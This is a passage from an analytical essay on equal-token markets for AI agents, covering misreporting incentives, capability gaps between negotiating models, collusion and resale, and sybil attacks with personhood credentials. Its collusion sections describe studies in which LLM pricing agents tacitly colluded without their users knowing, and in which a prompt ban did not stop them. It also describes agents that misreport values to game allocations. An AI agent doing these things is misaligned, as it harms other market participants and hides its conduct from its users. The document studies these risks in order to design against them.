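In general, a student could gain by undervaluing whatever she was certain to get. This advice is simple and could spread quickly among students. Budish and colleagues had not predicted this strategy and had worked on the project for over a year before their search found it.

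### Leaving free courses out of the comparison

Their remedy is to stop counting things that nobody has to compete for. They call a course *contested* if its price is above zero. Under the new rule, if student $i$ drew a larger starting budget than student $j$, then $i$ must like her own schedule $x_i$ at least as much as any schedule she could put together from $j$'s courses and the free ones:

$$u_i(x_i) \ge u_i(S) \quad \text{for every } S \subseteq x_j \cup \{k : p_k = 0\}.$$

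If Ana reports honestly, she now compares her project alone, worth 60, with the project and the popular course together, worth 110. The rule protects her without her having to lie, so she has no reason to understate the project's value.

At the Ivy League school, the contested rule reduced the number of students who could gain by misreporting from 15 to 1 when they knew everyone's reports, and from 11 to 0 when they knew only what reports were typical. The one remaining student could gain 0.02%. The mechanism is still strategy-proof in the large (SP-L) because the rule is stricter than the ordinary one.

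If the final budgets stayed in the same order as the starting ones, the allocation would always satisfy the contested rule, since Ana could afford anything Ben could and free courses would add nothing to the cost. Both of the earlier lies work because the software changes that order after it receives the reports.

The search found one kind of lie that can still work. Suppose Ben wants the cheap course most and the popular one second, while Ana wants only the popular one. If Ben's budget is enough larger than Ana's, he can afford both. Ana can pretend that the cheap course is her second choice. If Ben then took both courses, her reported demand would overfill the cheap one, so the software may keep his budget too low for the popular one. Budish and colleagues suspect that a similar lie would work even if the software never adjusted budgets, because Ana's false demand would raise the price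 of the cheap course and leave Ben with less to spend. They couldn't test this because the older algorithm was too slow.

### What the search could have missed

The search changed the value of only one course at each step, so it would miss a lie that works only if a student changes two values at once. It also never tried false claims about timetable clashes or degree requirements. With only five runs per attempt, it could also have discarded some profitable lies by chance. On the other hand, it could test a lie by its result in the real market, which no student can do. The search also started from the values students had reported on the form, and treated any exaggerations in them as true.

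The results also come from one term at each of three fairly small schools, because the search required too much computation to run on the largest ones. Budish and colleagues cite a 2015 study that found the opposite result in a much smaller market. Mason Wright and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik adapted A-CEEI and the draft to forming teams. With 17 students ranking each other, their version of A-CEEI was significantly easier to manipulate than their version of the draft.

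So the evidence supports honest reporting as a good policy for a student in a market like these three, when the software uses the contested rule and nobody coordinates false reports with others. The evidence is weaker for AI agents, because an agent in a market that runs every minute could try thousands of false reports and learn which ones improve its allocation, while a student bids only a few times before graduating. An organiser could have a learning system search for such reports in simulated markets before real agents trade, and repeat the search whenever the algorithm changes.

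## Do more capable AI agents still get better outcomes?

Ana and Ben can have equal budgets but agents of very unequal ability. Tomašev and colleagues propose giving every agent the same amount of currency, partly to address this inequality. They expect it to give every agent the same purchasing and negotiating power. Whether it would do so depends on what the stronger agent is better at.

| What the stronger agent does better | Does this still help in a large, one-off market where software computes the prices? |
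|---|---|
| Misreports preferences to move prices | Hardly, because one report barely moves them |
| Forecasts prices | No, because the software finds the prices after the agents report |
| Bargains | No, because everyone faces the same prices |
| Searches for good combinations of items | Partly, because the software does the searching but needs to know what each combination is worth |
| Learns what its user wants | Yes |
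| Gets more out of what it wins | Yes |

Strategy-proofness in the large deals only with attempts to move prices. It is the central price calculation that makes forecasting and bargaining pointless.

In the earlier market with ten people like Ana, ten like Ben and ten units of each good, compute costs 4/3 tokens and data costs 2/3. No false report gains anything there. But suppose one of the Anas has a weak agent, which thinks a unit of compute is worth 1.5 to her when it is worth 4. The agent spends her token on 1.5 units of data, which gives her a utility of 1.5, while the other Anas get 3.

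Forecasting becomes useful again when tokens can be saved from one day to the next, because an agent saving for an urgent day has to predict both its user's needs and the other bids. The guarantees for repeated auctions protect a participant whose agent follows a particular strategy, but an agent that forecasts well may get her more than the guarantee. In a market with few participants, a more capable agent is also more likely to notice that its user can affect a price.

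### Project Deal

The best evidence on agents of unequal capability trading for real people comes from Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026). In December 2025, Anthropic set up an experimental marketplace for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Everyone had a budget of $100. Afterwards, Anthropic gave each person a gift card for that amount, plus the value of what they sold and minus the value of what they bought.

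The agents then listed items, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting their users. Anthropic ran four copies of this market in parallel. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. In one of the all-Opus markets, the deals were real. The agents made 186 of them, worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in their belongings and exchanged them.

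| Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | Estimate | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance of selling a listed item | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price received as seller | $2.68 more | 0.030 |
| Price paid as buyer | $2.45 less | 0.015 |
| Satisfaction with deals, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher | 0.378 |

(The p-value is the chance of finding a difference at least this large if the model made no difference.)

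These are large effects for a market where the median price was $12 and the average participant made between five and six deals. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bike for $38, and Opus sold the same bike to the same buyer for $65. The price estimates imply that an item would cost about $5 more if Opus sold it to Haiku than if Haiku sold it to Opus. When both sides had the same model, the two effects nearly cancelled out. The estimates may be somewhat too high, because Anthropic could compare prices only for deals that went through, and Opus may have been better at finding promising ones.

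People with the weaker model did not seem to notice. On a seven-point scale where 4 is the fair midpoint, participants rated the fairness of the deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked their results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result. That sample is too small to show that the difference was imperceptible, since it is compatible with anywhere from about 41% to 78% of people preferring the Opus result. But these participants could compare the results of all four markets, whereas an ordinary user would see only one.

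Telling an agent to negotiate aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but almost all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set in their interviews. A user with a weak agent may therefore be unable to compensate with tougher instructions. However, Anthropic notes that Imas, Lee and Misra found in 2025 that prompts did affect how well agents performed.

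Everyone started with the same $100, but the users of stronger agents still got better prices, so equal budgets don't equalise bargaining. The experiment didn't test a pseudo-market, however. The agents were spending real money, so their users kept whatever they saved. People traded their own belongings, so someone with more desirable things could earn more. Each pair of agents also negotiated its own price. If software had calculated one price for the bike, a weak agent couldn't have lost its user $27 by haggling badly.

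It could still have bought the wrong thing. In the real market, an Opus agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned.

### How much does bargaining skill matter?

In *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025), nine language models negotiated with one another over real cars, electronics and homes. Both agents knew the retail price. The seller's agent also knew an estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent knew its own budget. Compared with negotiations in which DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, played both sides, buyers with a weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, and sellers with a weaker model received 7% to 14% less.

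These percentages come from only 39 products and mostly reflect expensive homes, since the average payment was about $1.4 million. The researchers also chose the strong and weak models by how well they had negotiated in the same study, so some gap was to be expected. In a cleaner test of six sizes of one model family, Qwen2.5, larger models generally got better deals as both buyers and sellers.

Some of the weak agents' mistakes couldn't happen in a pseudo-market. Qwen2.5-7B agreed to prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases, which software that computes allocations would prevent. Other buyers revealed a generous budget early, and sellers then pushed the price up towards it, sometimes above retail. In an equal-budget market, everyone knows everyone else's budget from the start. That is harmless if all participants face the same prices, but it could hurt agents if they haggled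 over tokens.

Even a 2% gap could matter, because agents may trade far more often than people do. Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could widen the gap between people with good and bad agents. If a weak agent lost 2% every time it traded, and kept trading the same holdings, its user would have only 36% left after 50 trades. Tokens that agents can spend only once, at centrally set prices, prevent losses from compounding in this way.

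Greater capability doesn't always bring a larger share, though. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that in supply-chain negotiations between nine models, capability mainly affected how much value a deal created. The split depended on the model's developer and how patient the agent was. The most capable models also took the longest to agree, averaging 3.25 rounds, compared with 2.75 for the least capable, which is a disadvantage when agents lose value by waiting.

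### Agents under central rules

*Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino, 2026) compared free negotiation with central rules in small markets where five agents each needed one of five places. Under random priority, one of the central rules, at least 99% of the results were efficient in every setting. When agents were paired at random to negotiate, at most 46% were. Agents that could choose whom to approach did better, but usually worse than under random priority.

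Central rules don't guarantee that agents will report sensibly. Under random priority, 99% to 100% of the agents' reports were honest, compared with 40% to 60% in earlier experiments with people. Top trading cycles, in which participants exchange priorities, is also strategy-proof, but Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was honest only about 70% to 90% of the time under it. Some markets under this rule gave efficient results less than half the time. So a weak agent in a pseudo-market might harm its user by trying to outsmart a mechanism that rewards honesty. The study tested its two models separately, so it can't show how unequal agents would fare against each other.

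Bidding involves more skills than reporting does. *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (Ahmed, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market in which language models acted as sellers. Over about 80 rounds, each model competed with three simple programs, offering products and prices to 24 customers whose preferences it didn't know. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, earned $2,976, and the worst, GPT-5.4 with no reasoning effort, earned $266. With high effort, GPT-5.4 earned $1,936, so a user who could pay for more reasoning would have earned about seven times as much.

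Newer models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 earned about half as much as Opus 4.6 at the highest effort setting, and a simple statistical learning method did better than several of the language models. Profit depended most on how much a model charged when it won, and skill at pricing is no use in a market where nobody sets prices. Learning hidden preferences would still matter there. When half the customers' tastes changed without warning, the win rates of two of the models that had learned fastest fell by an average of 19 percentage points and didn't recover. An agent that knows its user well might similarly keep relying on an outdated understanding of what they want.

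None of these experiments combined fixed token budgets with centrally computed prices. They provide evidence about individual skills an agent needs, but how much each skill helps in a pseudo-market depends on that market's rules.

### A common proxy

An organiser has good reason to remove bargaining from the market, because when two agents bargain over the price of one item, whatever one side gains, the other loses. But an agent that understands its user better can create value. If the weak agent in the market of twenty had reported correctly, its user's utility would have doubled and nobody else's would have changed, because the prices would have stayed the same. The organiser should therefore try to improve weak agents' understanding of their users without restricting strong agents.

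One way to reduce differences between agents is to offer everyone the same proxy, like the language model that answered questions for students in simulations by Soumalias and colleagues. In those simulations, a proxy with 70% accuracy got students schedules worth nearly 50% more on average than a proxy with 55% accuracy. The template for comparing schedules affected accuracy more than the choice between Llama and ChatGPT, and an organiser could give everyone that template cheaply.

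A common proxy could also ask users fewer questions, which would help people who have little time to answer them. *Accelerated Preference Elicitation with LLM-Based Proxies* (Huang, Lock and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments on auctions for bundles that reached approximately efficient results with a fifth of the questions that classical methods needed.

The same proxy may serve some people less well than others, because it could misinterpret those who write in a less common language or have unusual needs. If it overrated one dataset for every user, all of them would bid for it and push up the price, whereas the mistakes of many different agents might partly cancel out. A rich user could also still hire a better agent to write the description that the proxy reads.

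It seems best to make the common proxy the default and let people replace or correct its report. This leaves some inequality, but forcing people to use a proxy that misunderstands them would be worse.

### Simpler reports and published forecasts

A simple reporting language gives a strong agent less room to use its abilities. If agents can only mark items as acceptable or unacceptable, they gain little from estimating values to the second decimal place. But a simple language works less well for people with complicated needs, such as Ana, who couldn't indicate on a form that her certificate required all three courses. A better compromise is a short form for most users, with an option to add combinations.

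Published price forecasts would help in markets where agents place their own bids. Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026), in *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, tested whether small models can use such forecasts. They gave six models a menu of five or seven bids, the chance of winning with each, and the value of the item. The best choice is the bid $b$ that maximises

$$\hat p(b)\,(v-b),$$

where $v$ is the item's value and $\hat p(b)$ is the estimated chance of winning. A calculator can solve this instantly.

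The models often failed to choose the best bid, even though they rarely made arithmetic errors. When their reasoning was limited to 768 tokens (word fragments, not the market's currency), their wrong answers cost 7% to 17% of the profit that the calculator's bids would have earned on auctions from eBay. Sometimes a model worked out which bid was best and then chose another, usually a higher one.

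A forecast alone therefore doesn't put agents on an equal footing. The organiser could also supply a recommended bid. When Khaleti and colleagues flagged answers that contradicted the model's own calculations and replaced them with the calculator's bid, the models recovered 84% to 100% of the calculator's advantage over bidding without reasoning, compared with 42% to 85% before the correction. The calculator needs the item's value as an input, though, so it can't help an agent that has misunderstood its user.

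Price forecasts can also change the prices they predict. If the organiser announces that midnight slots will be cheap, many agents may move their jobs to midnight and drive up the price. In a one-off market, the organiser can avoid this by computing prices from the agents' reports, without using forecasts.

### Compute limits

Reasoning effort made a sevenfold difference to GPT-5.4's profit, which suggests capping how much each agent may compute. But tight caps can hurt the weakest agents most. With at most 1,024 tokens of reasoning, five of the models that Khaleti and colleagues tested earned between 85% and 97% of the best possible expected profit on the eBay auctions. With up to 4,096 tokens, all five earned between 96% and 98%, and a model with 4 billion parameters did as well as one with 14 billion.

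The lowest of the earlier scores is partly due to how the researchers asked that model for its answer. The other scores were already close under the tighter limit, at 95% to 97%, but the gap still narrowed under the looser one, where all four models scored about 98%. For a simple decision like this, enough reasoning seems to make up for a smaller model. The extra reasoning cost at most about a cent per decision, so an organiser could afford to provide it.

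In harder markets, agents might keep gaining from more computation long after everyone had a reasonable minimum. Limiting computation could then be worthwhile, but an organiser can't see what an agent computes on its user's own hardware. It can limit what agents do inside the market, for example by accepting one report per round or refusing to run thousands of trial reports. These limits also make it harder for an agent to search for false reports that would get it a better outcome.

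### When the same bundle is worth more to some people

Even with perfect reports and identical proxies, some people can do more with their bundles than others. In the original example with two people, suppose Ben gets a better agent that achieves twice as much with each hour of compute. He now values a unit of compute at 4, as Ana does, so the price of a unit rises from 4/3 to 1.6 tokens. Ben's utility rises from 1.5 to 2.5, and Ana's falls from 3 to 2.5.

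Ana loses as much as she did earlier, when Ben pretended to value compute almost as highly as she did. This time his report is true, so protections against misreporting can't help her.

Outside wealth can have the same effect, but it can also help other participants. Suppose instead that Ana buys a private cluster, which triples the value of the shared data to her but doesn't change the value of the shared compute. She now spends most of her token on data, so the price of compute falls. Her utility rises to 3.5, and Ben's rises to 1.75 because he wants compute more than data. If Ben had mainly wanted data, her purchase would have hurt him.

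Wealth can also make the same allocation more profitable without affecting prices. Suppose Ana's company has customers who pay $100 for the result of each query, while Ben can earn only $1 from each of his. If they get 100 queries each, Ana earns $10,000 and Ben earns $100. Ben may not envy Ana's queries, since he has no such customers, but the market has widened the gap between their incomes.

An organiser could narrow differences in skill by bundling standard software with the compute, so that an hour is worth more to people with weak agents. It could also auction finished work, such as translated pages, instead of hours of compute. An agent's skill at using the hardware would no longer matter, but Ben couldn't use his share for anything the organiser didn't offer.

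## What do collusion, side payments and resale do to equal budgets?

In the market with ten Anas and ten Bens, one Ben gained nothing by claiming that a unit of compute was worth 3 to him instead of 2, because the honest Bens adjusted what they bought and the prices didn't move. If all ten Bens make the same claim, no honest Ben is left to adjust, and the lie works as it did when there was only one Ben. If the Bens share what they get evenly, each Ben's share is worth 1.67 by his true values instead of 1.5, while the value each Ana gets falls from 3 to 2.67.

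The lie pays only if most of the Bens tell it.

| Bens who claim 3 | Price of compute, data | Average for a lying Ben | Each honest Ben | Each Ana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/3, 2/3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.4, 0.6 | 1.43 | 1.67 | 2.86 |
| 5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 7 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.52 | 2 | 2.67 |
| 10 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1.67 | – | 2.67 |

Lying never helps the liars when there are fewer than seven of them, and when there are four or more, the honest Bens benefit because they can buy data cheaply. Even when all ten lie, each would do better to leave the group and tell the truth, because his token would then buy two units of data. Ten independent agents would therefore probably abandon the conspiracy, but ten copies of the same agent, all following the same rule, might not.

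Adding people doesn't solve the problem. With a million Anas and a million Bens, the Bens still gain from the lie whenever more than two-thirds of them tell it. Strategy-proofness in the large limits what one person can gain when the others report independently, so it doesn't protect against a group that grows along with the market. The customers of a popular AI provider could easily be such a group.

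### Coordination without an agreement

Copies of a model can act alike without communicating. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four inexpensive language models set prices in a simulated market. Each model made an opening choice 220 times, before seeing any prices. Every copy of Google's Gemini chose 3.00 and every copy of Anthropic's Claude chose 2.50, but the choices of the OpenAI and DeepSeek models varied widely.

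*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the same answer without communicating. Groups from the same model family matched substantially more often than mixed groups. More reasoning didn't help, which suggests that the matches came from shared habits rather than reasoning about what the others would do.

Agents in a token market would represent different users, so their reports would vary more than these answers did. But the Bens need only a shared tendency to overstate compute, not identical reports.

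A provider could also discover the lie by accident while testing a version of its agent that exaggerates the value of compute. If half the Bens get the new version, they do worse than the other half, and the provider drops it. If the provider instead updates every Ben's agent at once and compares this month's results with last month's, the new version looks like an improvement, even if nobody there knows why. If the provider also serves the Anas, it has taken from some of its customers to give to others.

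Asking people directly would have corrected the mistake Cara's agent made, and it also works here. If the organiser shows each Ben a few other bundles he could afford, that Ben will see that his token buys two units of data and will take them. Once at least seven Bens have corrected their reports this way, the prices return to 4/3 and 2/3.

### Language models that collude over prices

Most experiments on collusion between language models concern sellers who set prices in dollars. The best-known one, in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 rounds. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit and didn't mention collusion, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. They quickly settled on prices above the competitive level, at which neither firm could gain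 by changing its own price alone.

Small differences in the wording of instructions affected prices. Agents charged more when their instructions repeated the goal of profit than when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. To find out why, the researchers rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's notes with notes about avoiding a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also colluded.

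Fish and colleagues point out that users may not know that their AI agents are colluding. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead them to collude with other sellers, it answered that it wouldn't.

How far collusion survives as markets grow is less clear. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that prices were 22% above the competitive level with two patient agents, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five. But in Lee's four-seller markets, Claude and Gemini captured 79% and 72% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. I wouldn't assume from either study that a particular number of agents is safe, and neither tested a market with anywhere near thousands of agents.

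Using different models doesn't reliably prevent collusion either. In Lee's experiment, two Geminis and two Claudes captured 92% of the extra profit, more than either model did alone, while one copy of each of the four models captured only 2%. Keppo and colleagues found that collusion weakened when agents differed in patience or access to data, but not when they differed in size. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) also found that mixed groups of sellers didn't always collude less. Sellers colluded significantly more when they could talk to each other, so organisers have good reason not to give agents a shared message board.

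These results don't transfer directly to an equal-budget market. No agent sets a price when software computes them all. Leftover tokens are worthless, so lower prices don't benefit participants as a group. If everyone offered half as many tokens for everything, all the prices would halve and everyone would get the same bundles as before. Unlike a cartel of sellers, which profits at its customers' expense, a cartel in a token market can profit only at the expense of participants outside it.

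Repeated token auctions are more vulnerable to collusion because agents choose their own bids and see the results. Fish and colleagues found similar collusion in first-price auctions. If Ana's and Ben's agents never bid against each other, they win slots for fewer tokens and have more left to outbid Cara. They might not need to arrange this. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which firms run by language models, each selling several products, divided the market between them without communicating.

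Telling agents not to collude may achieve little. Lee reports that Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found in 2026 that a prohibition in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, but outside enforcement did.

### Selling tokens for money

Collusion can work without payments between participants. Side payments bring in outside money, and with it the differences in wealth that equal budgets were meant to exclude.

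Suppose one of the ten Anas is rich and pays two Bens $20 each for their tokens. She now has 3 tokens and buys 2.25 units of compute. Prices don't change, because the remaining Bens switch some of their spending from compute to data. The buyer and both sellers prefer this outcome and nobody else is affected, which is a good argument for allowing such trades.

But if she buys four tokens instead of two, the price of compute rises to 1.4 tokens. The nine other Anas fall from 3 to 2.86, although they took no part in the deal. (The six remaining Bens gain, because data becomes cheaper.)

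Resale also puts pressure on people who need cash. Someone who is behind on rent may sell their tokens every week and never use their equal claim to compute. The usual reply, as with Tobin's rations, is that people who prefer cash should be free to sell. But an organiser who accepts this argument hardly needs tokens, because they could auction the compute and data for dollars and split the proceeds equally among everyone. Poor people would then get cash without having to find a buyer.

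So I think a ban on selling tokens is hard to defend unless the organiser has a reason, like Tobin's, to distribute this particular good more equally than money.

A ban on transferring tokens wouldn't stop people from paying each other to misreport what they value. In the original market with one Ana and one Ben, Ana could pay Ben to claim that compute is worthless to him. She would then get all the compute and he would get all the data. Her utility would rise from 3 to 4 and his would fall from 1.5 to 1, so a large enough payment could leave both better off. The deal involves no transfer of tokens, and Ben's report looks the same as an honest report from someone who only needs data.

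### Selling what the tokens bought

The prospect of resale after the market closes changes what agents report beforehand. Suppose outside buyers will pay $40 for a unit of compute and $10 for a unit of data. An agent that wants the most money for its user will report that a unit of compute is worth four times as much as a unit of data, whatever the user needs. If all 20 agents do this, each token is in effect a voucher for $25, and the reports no longer show who needs what.

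People with no use for either good now have a reason to join. If 80 of them do, each token is worth only $5, and the original 20 users have to pay dollars for most of what they used to get with tokens.

Similarly, some firms use software to book free appointments as soon as they appear and then sell them, as *How to Avoid Black Markets for Appointments With Online Booking Systems* (Hakimov, Heller and colleagues, 2019) describes. People paid up to $500 for an appointment at the German consulates in Beirut, Tehran and Shanghai. In China, appointments at prestigious hospitals sold for up to 50 times their official price.

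Checking names at the appointment didn't prevent this. The scalper booked a slot under a fake name, found a customer, cancelled the booking, and immediately rebooked the slot under the customer's name. Some fake bookings were never cancelled, so slots went unused while people were desperate for them.

Students sell course seats in much the same way. At UCLA, the seller drops the course at an agreed time and the buyer enrols at once. The student newspaper, Daily Bruin (2024), found that 69% of Reddit posts about these deals mentioned money. The highest specific offer was $300, for an economics course that several popular majors require. Chan's *What is ‘course trading’?* reported prices from HK$100 to HK$2,000 in Hong Kong during the Covid-19 pandemic. AACRAO's *An Unusual Honor Code Violation* (2014) reported that Emory University students with early registration times held seats for their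 friends.

Two students at the University of Chicago built a platform for selling seats, called Pollinate. One of them told Times Higher Education, for *Platform helps US students sell slots on oversubscribed courses* (2022), that the average price was only $30, which he said a student would gladly pay to match his sister's timetable and save money by commuting with her. Students at Cornell protested that the platform would further disadvantage low-income students. Both sides have a point, because $30 is a small price for a convenient timetable to some students but more than others can spare.

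UCLA and Emory let some students register before others, which leaves many seats with students who don't want them much. An equal-budget market should leave fewer such seats because it has reportedly already used up the gains from swapping courses for courses. The remaining trades would mostly be seats for money, which would again let wealth affect who gets a seat.

### Making resale harder

Hakimov and colleagues propose collecting applications for a period, such as a day, and then allocating the slots by lottery. Each slot carries the applicant's name, and a cancelled slot goes into the next day's draw. A scalper can still cancel a booking but can't pass the slot to a customer, and a customer has the same chance of winning by applying directly as by going through the scalper.

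The remedy needs both named applications and a random draw. Without names, a scalper could enter thousands of fake applications, win nearly all the slots and sell them. If slots still went to the fastest applicants, a scalper could book directly in customers' names, and people who expected to be too slow on their own would pay for the service.

In laboratory tests, scalpers regularly entered the market and profited under the old system when demand was high. Under the new system, fewer than 20% entered in the final round, and they made no profit.

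Delay alone is much weaker. The German Foreign Office tried waiting before it reopened cancelled slots, among other measures, and scalpers remained active. Software can check for reopened slots at any hour, so an unpredictable delay may even help scalpers. Hong Kong Polytechnic University planned to hold back dropped places for a while. This makes it harder to time a handover, but the fastest student still gets the place when it reopens.

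In a token market, the organiser could put returned items into another round, where people bid with their remaining tokens or exchange one item for another. This would help people whose plans had changed, without using dollars. The rounds would have to be frequent for compute, because if someone gives up a slot an hour before it starts, an overnight draw would be too late to reassign it.

Putting allocations in a named person's name works well for visas and courses, where that person has to turn up, but badly for compute. Ben can run Ana's job under his own name and send her the results, so neither of them has to cancel or rebook anything. The organiser would have to inspect people's jobs to catch this, and many users would reasonably object. Ben could also rent out his whole account, which is a problem of identity control.

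Even if everyone else coordinates, or one person buys up all the other tokens, each participant can still buy an equal share of every divisible good. That share is worth 2.5 to each Ana, so no joint lie by the ten Bens can leave her with less. In repeated auctions, Csóka's strategy guarantees a participant's fair floor in the long run against any joint plan by the others. But both guarantees protect only people who keep their own tokens, and a colluding group can still take whatever an honest participant would have had above the floor.

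## How can each person be held to one budget?

In a *sybil attack*, a participant registers under false identities, which shrinks the equal share that honest participants can otherwise count on. If Ana registers twice in the market she shares with Ben, the result is the same as when she had 2 tokens to his 1. Her utility rises from 3 to 4, and his falls from 1.5 to 1, the value to him of a third of everything.

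### When a false identity pays

A person gains little by misreporting their preferences in a large market, but a second budget is worth more there than in a small one. In the market with ten Anas, ten Bens and ten units of each good, an Ana who registers twice raises her utility from 3 to 5.71, and everyone else loses about 5%. With a million people of each kind, she would almost double her utility, and everyone else's loss would be too small to notice. Strategy-proofness in the large doesn't rule this out, because it assumes each person submits only one report.

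A false identity that costs $c$ and lasts $T$ weeks is profitable if $vT > c$, where $v$ is the weekly value of the extra budget. In the resale example, each token was in effect a $25 voucher. If the organiser issued one every week, an identity that lasted a year would be worth $1,300, and a new email address costs nothing.

The organiser could also ban people who cheat. Suppose Ana has $k$ false identities, and the organiser catches her with probability $q$ before she spends anything and cancels all her budgets. Cheating then pays if

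$$(1-q)(k+1)\,vT - kc > vT.$$

If identities are free, one false identity stops being worthwhile when $q$ reaches 50%, but 99 remain worthwhile until $q$ reaches 99%. The threat of a ban therefore deters small-scale cheats more than large-scale ones, unless the large-scale ones are much easier to catch.

Chores reverse the incentive to register more than once. If everyone has to earn one token, Ana gains by not registering, and two friends gain by posing as one person. The organiser then needs a complete list of the people who owe work, which is a different problem from spotting duplicates.

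### Why the market's rules aren't enough

An auction is *false-name-proof* if everyone does best by bidding honestly under a single name. In the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, each winner pays for the loss their presence causes the other bidders, and honest bidding is the best policy if no one can bid under several names. *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2002) shows that this auction is not false-name-proof.

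Suppose Ana values each of two items at $7, and Ben values the pair at $12 but has no use for one item alone. If Ana bids under one name, she wins both items and pays $12, because Ben would have won the pair without her. If she instead bids $7 for each item under a separate name, each name pays only $5. Without either name's bid, Ben would have gained $12 and the other name would have lost $7, a net gain of $5. Ana therefore pays $10 in total instead of $12.

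Yokoo and colleagues prove that no auction for bundles can be both false-name-proof and efficient. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction does resist false names in some simpler cases, such as when all the items are identical and nobody values an extra one more than the last. *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids* (Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara, 2000) had already presented an auction for bundles that resists false names but gives up some efficiency. In simulations, it did better than always selling everything as one bundle.

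In those auctions, a false name brings Ana no extra dollars. In a token market, every name comes with a new budget, so the problem is much worse. Suppose everyone wants as much compute as possible, and $n$ names submit identical reports. A rule that treats identical reports alike must give each name the same share, $s(n)$. Ana gains nothing from a second name only if

$$2\,s(n+1) \le s(n).$$

Each new name would have to cut everyone's share by at least half. With ten participants, nobody could have more than 1/512 of the compute, and at least 98% of it would go unused. A useful market therefore needs a way to tell people apart that doesn't depend on their reports.

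Computers can't hold each person to one budget by testing one another, as Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). If each identity has to solve a hard puzzle, someone whose hardware is 100 times as powerful as the weakest participant's can pass as 100 people. In a market for compute, this would give the largest budgets to people who already had the most computing power. The organiser would also have to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise Ana could pass under one name after another.

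Existing members could instead vouch for newcomers. But if a newcomer needs, say, five vouches, anyone who controls five identities can admit as many more as they like. Douceur concludes that without a central authority, sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* classified 90 papers that mention the problem and found no general solution. The most common proposal was still to test people's resources.

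Phone companies can serve as the authority instead of a government. For example, a market can allow one budget per phone number, but this isn't very safe because people can easily get several numbers.

### Checking that someone is a new person

*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that shows its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and can check for duplicates in three main ways.

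| What the issuer relies on | How one person might get two credentials | Who may be left out | Main privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government documents | Papers from two countries, or a forgery | People without official documents | The state learns who enrolled |
| Body measurements, such as iris scans | Paying someone else to enrol | People who live far from a scanner or refuse a scan | A leak of data that people can't change |
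| Vouching by members | Joining through separate social circles | People with few contacts | The issuer learns who knows whom |

Government documents are probably the cheapest option, because the state has already done most of the checking. Many passports contain a chip with signed data that a computer can verify. A photo of someone holding a driving licence is much weaker evidence, because AI can fake the photo. An issuer can record that someone has used a passport number without recording which credential it gave them. British Columbia's government already issues a similar credential. However, Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document, and warn that a hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents.

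The largest private system is World ID, which scans people's irises with a device called the Orb. Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3* gives the company's own figures for July 2026, when the Orb had verified over 18 million people. The project had raised about $492.5 million, or roughly $27 per verified person, though that money also pays for other things.

Duplicate checks get harder as such a system grows. If two people's scans had a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a system with 18 million people would wrongly reject about 1.8% of newcomers as duplicates, and a system with a billion people would wrongly reject most newcomers.

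World ID is free for users, and the company behind it plans to charge the apps that rely on it, according to Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity*. Regulators in several countries, including Spain, Brazil and Kenya, have resisted the company. It now plans to shrink operations in most of its markets and concentrate on five countries. A token market that accepted only World ID would therefore exclude most of the world.

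The issuer's incentives matter too. Dina (2026), in *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, reports on a sale of the project's cryptocurrency, which World originally gave to people in exchange for iris scans. An issuer whose currency gains value as more people enrol has less reason to turn away doubtful applicants. (Sam Altman co-founded both the company behind World ID and OpenAI, where several of the authors of *Personhood credentials* worked. The paper states that it doesn't endorse any particular system.)

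Vouching is better at showing that someone exists than at showing that they haven't already joined. Limiting how many vouches each member can give doesn't solve this. Suppose each newcomer needs three vouches. If every member can give three, each false member supplies as many vouches as it needed to join, so a dishonest group can keep growing. If every member can give only two, the dishonest group soon runs out of vouches, but so do honest people, and 1,000 founders could never admit more than 2,000 newcomers. Systems of this kind have also stayed small. Proof of Humanity, which relies partly on vouching, had roughly 17,000 members in 2022.

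### Several issuers, several budgets

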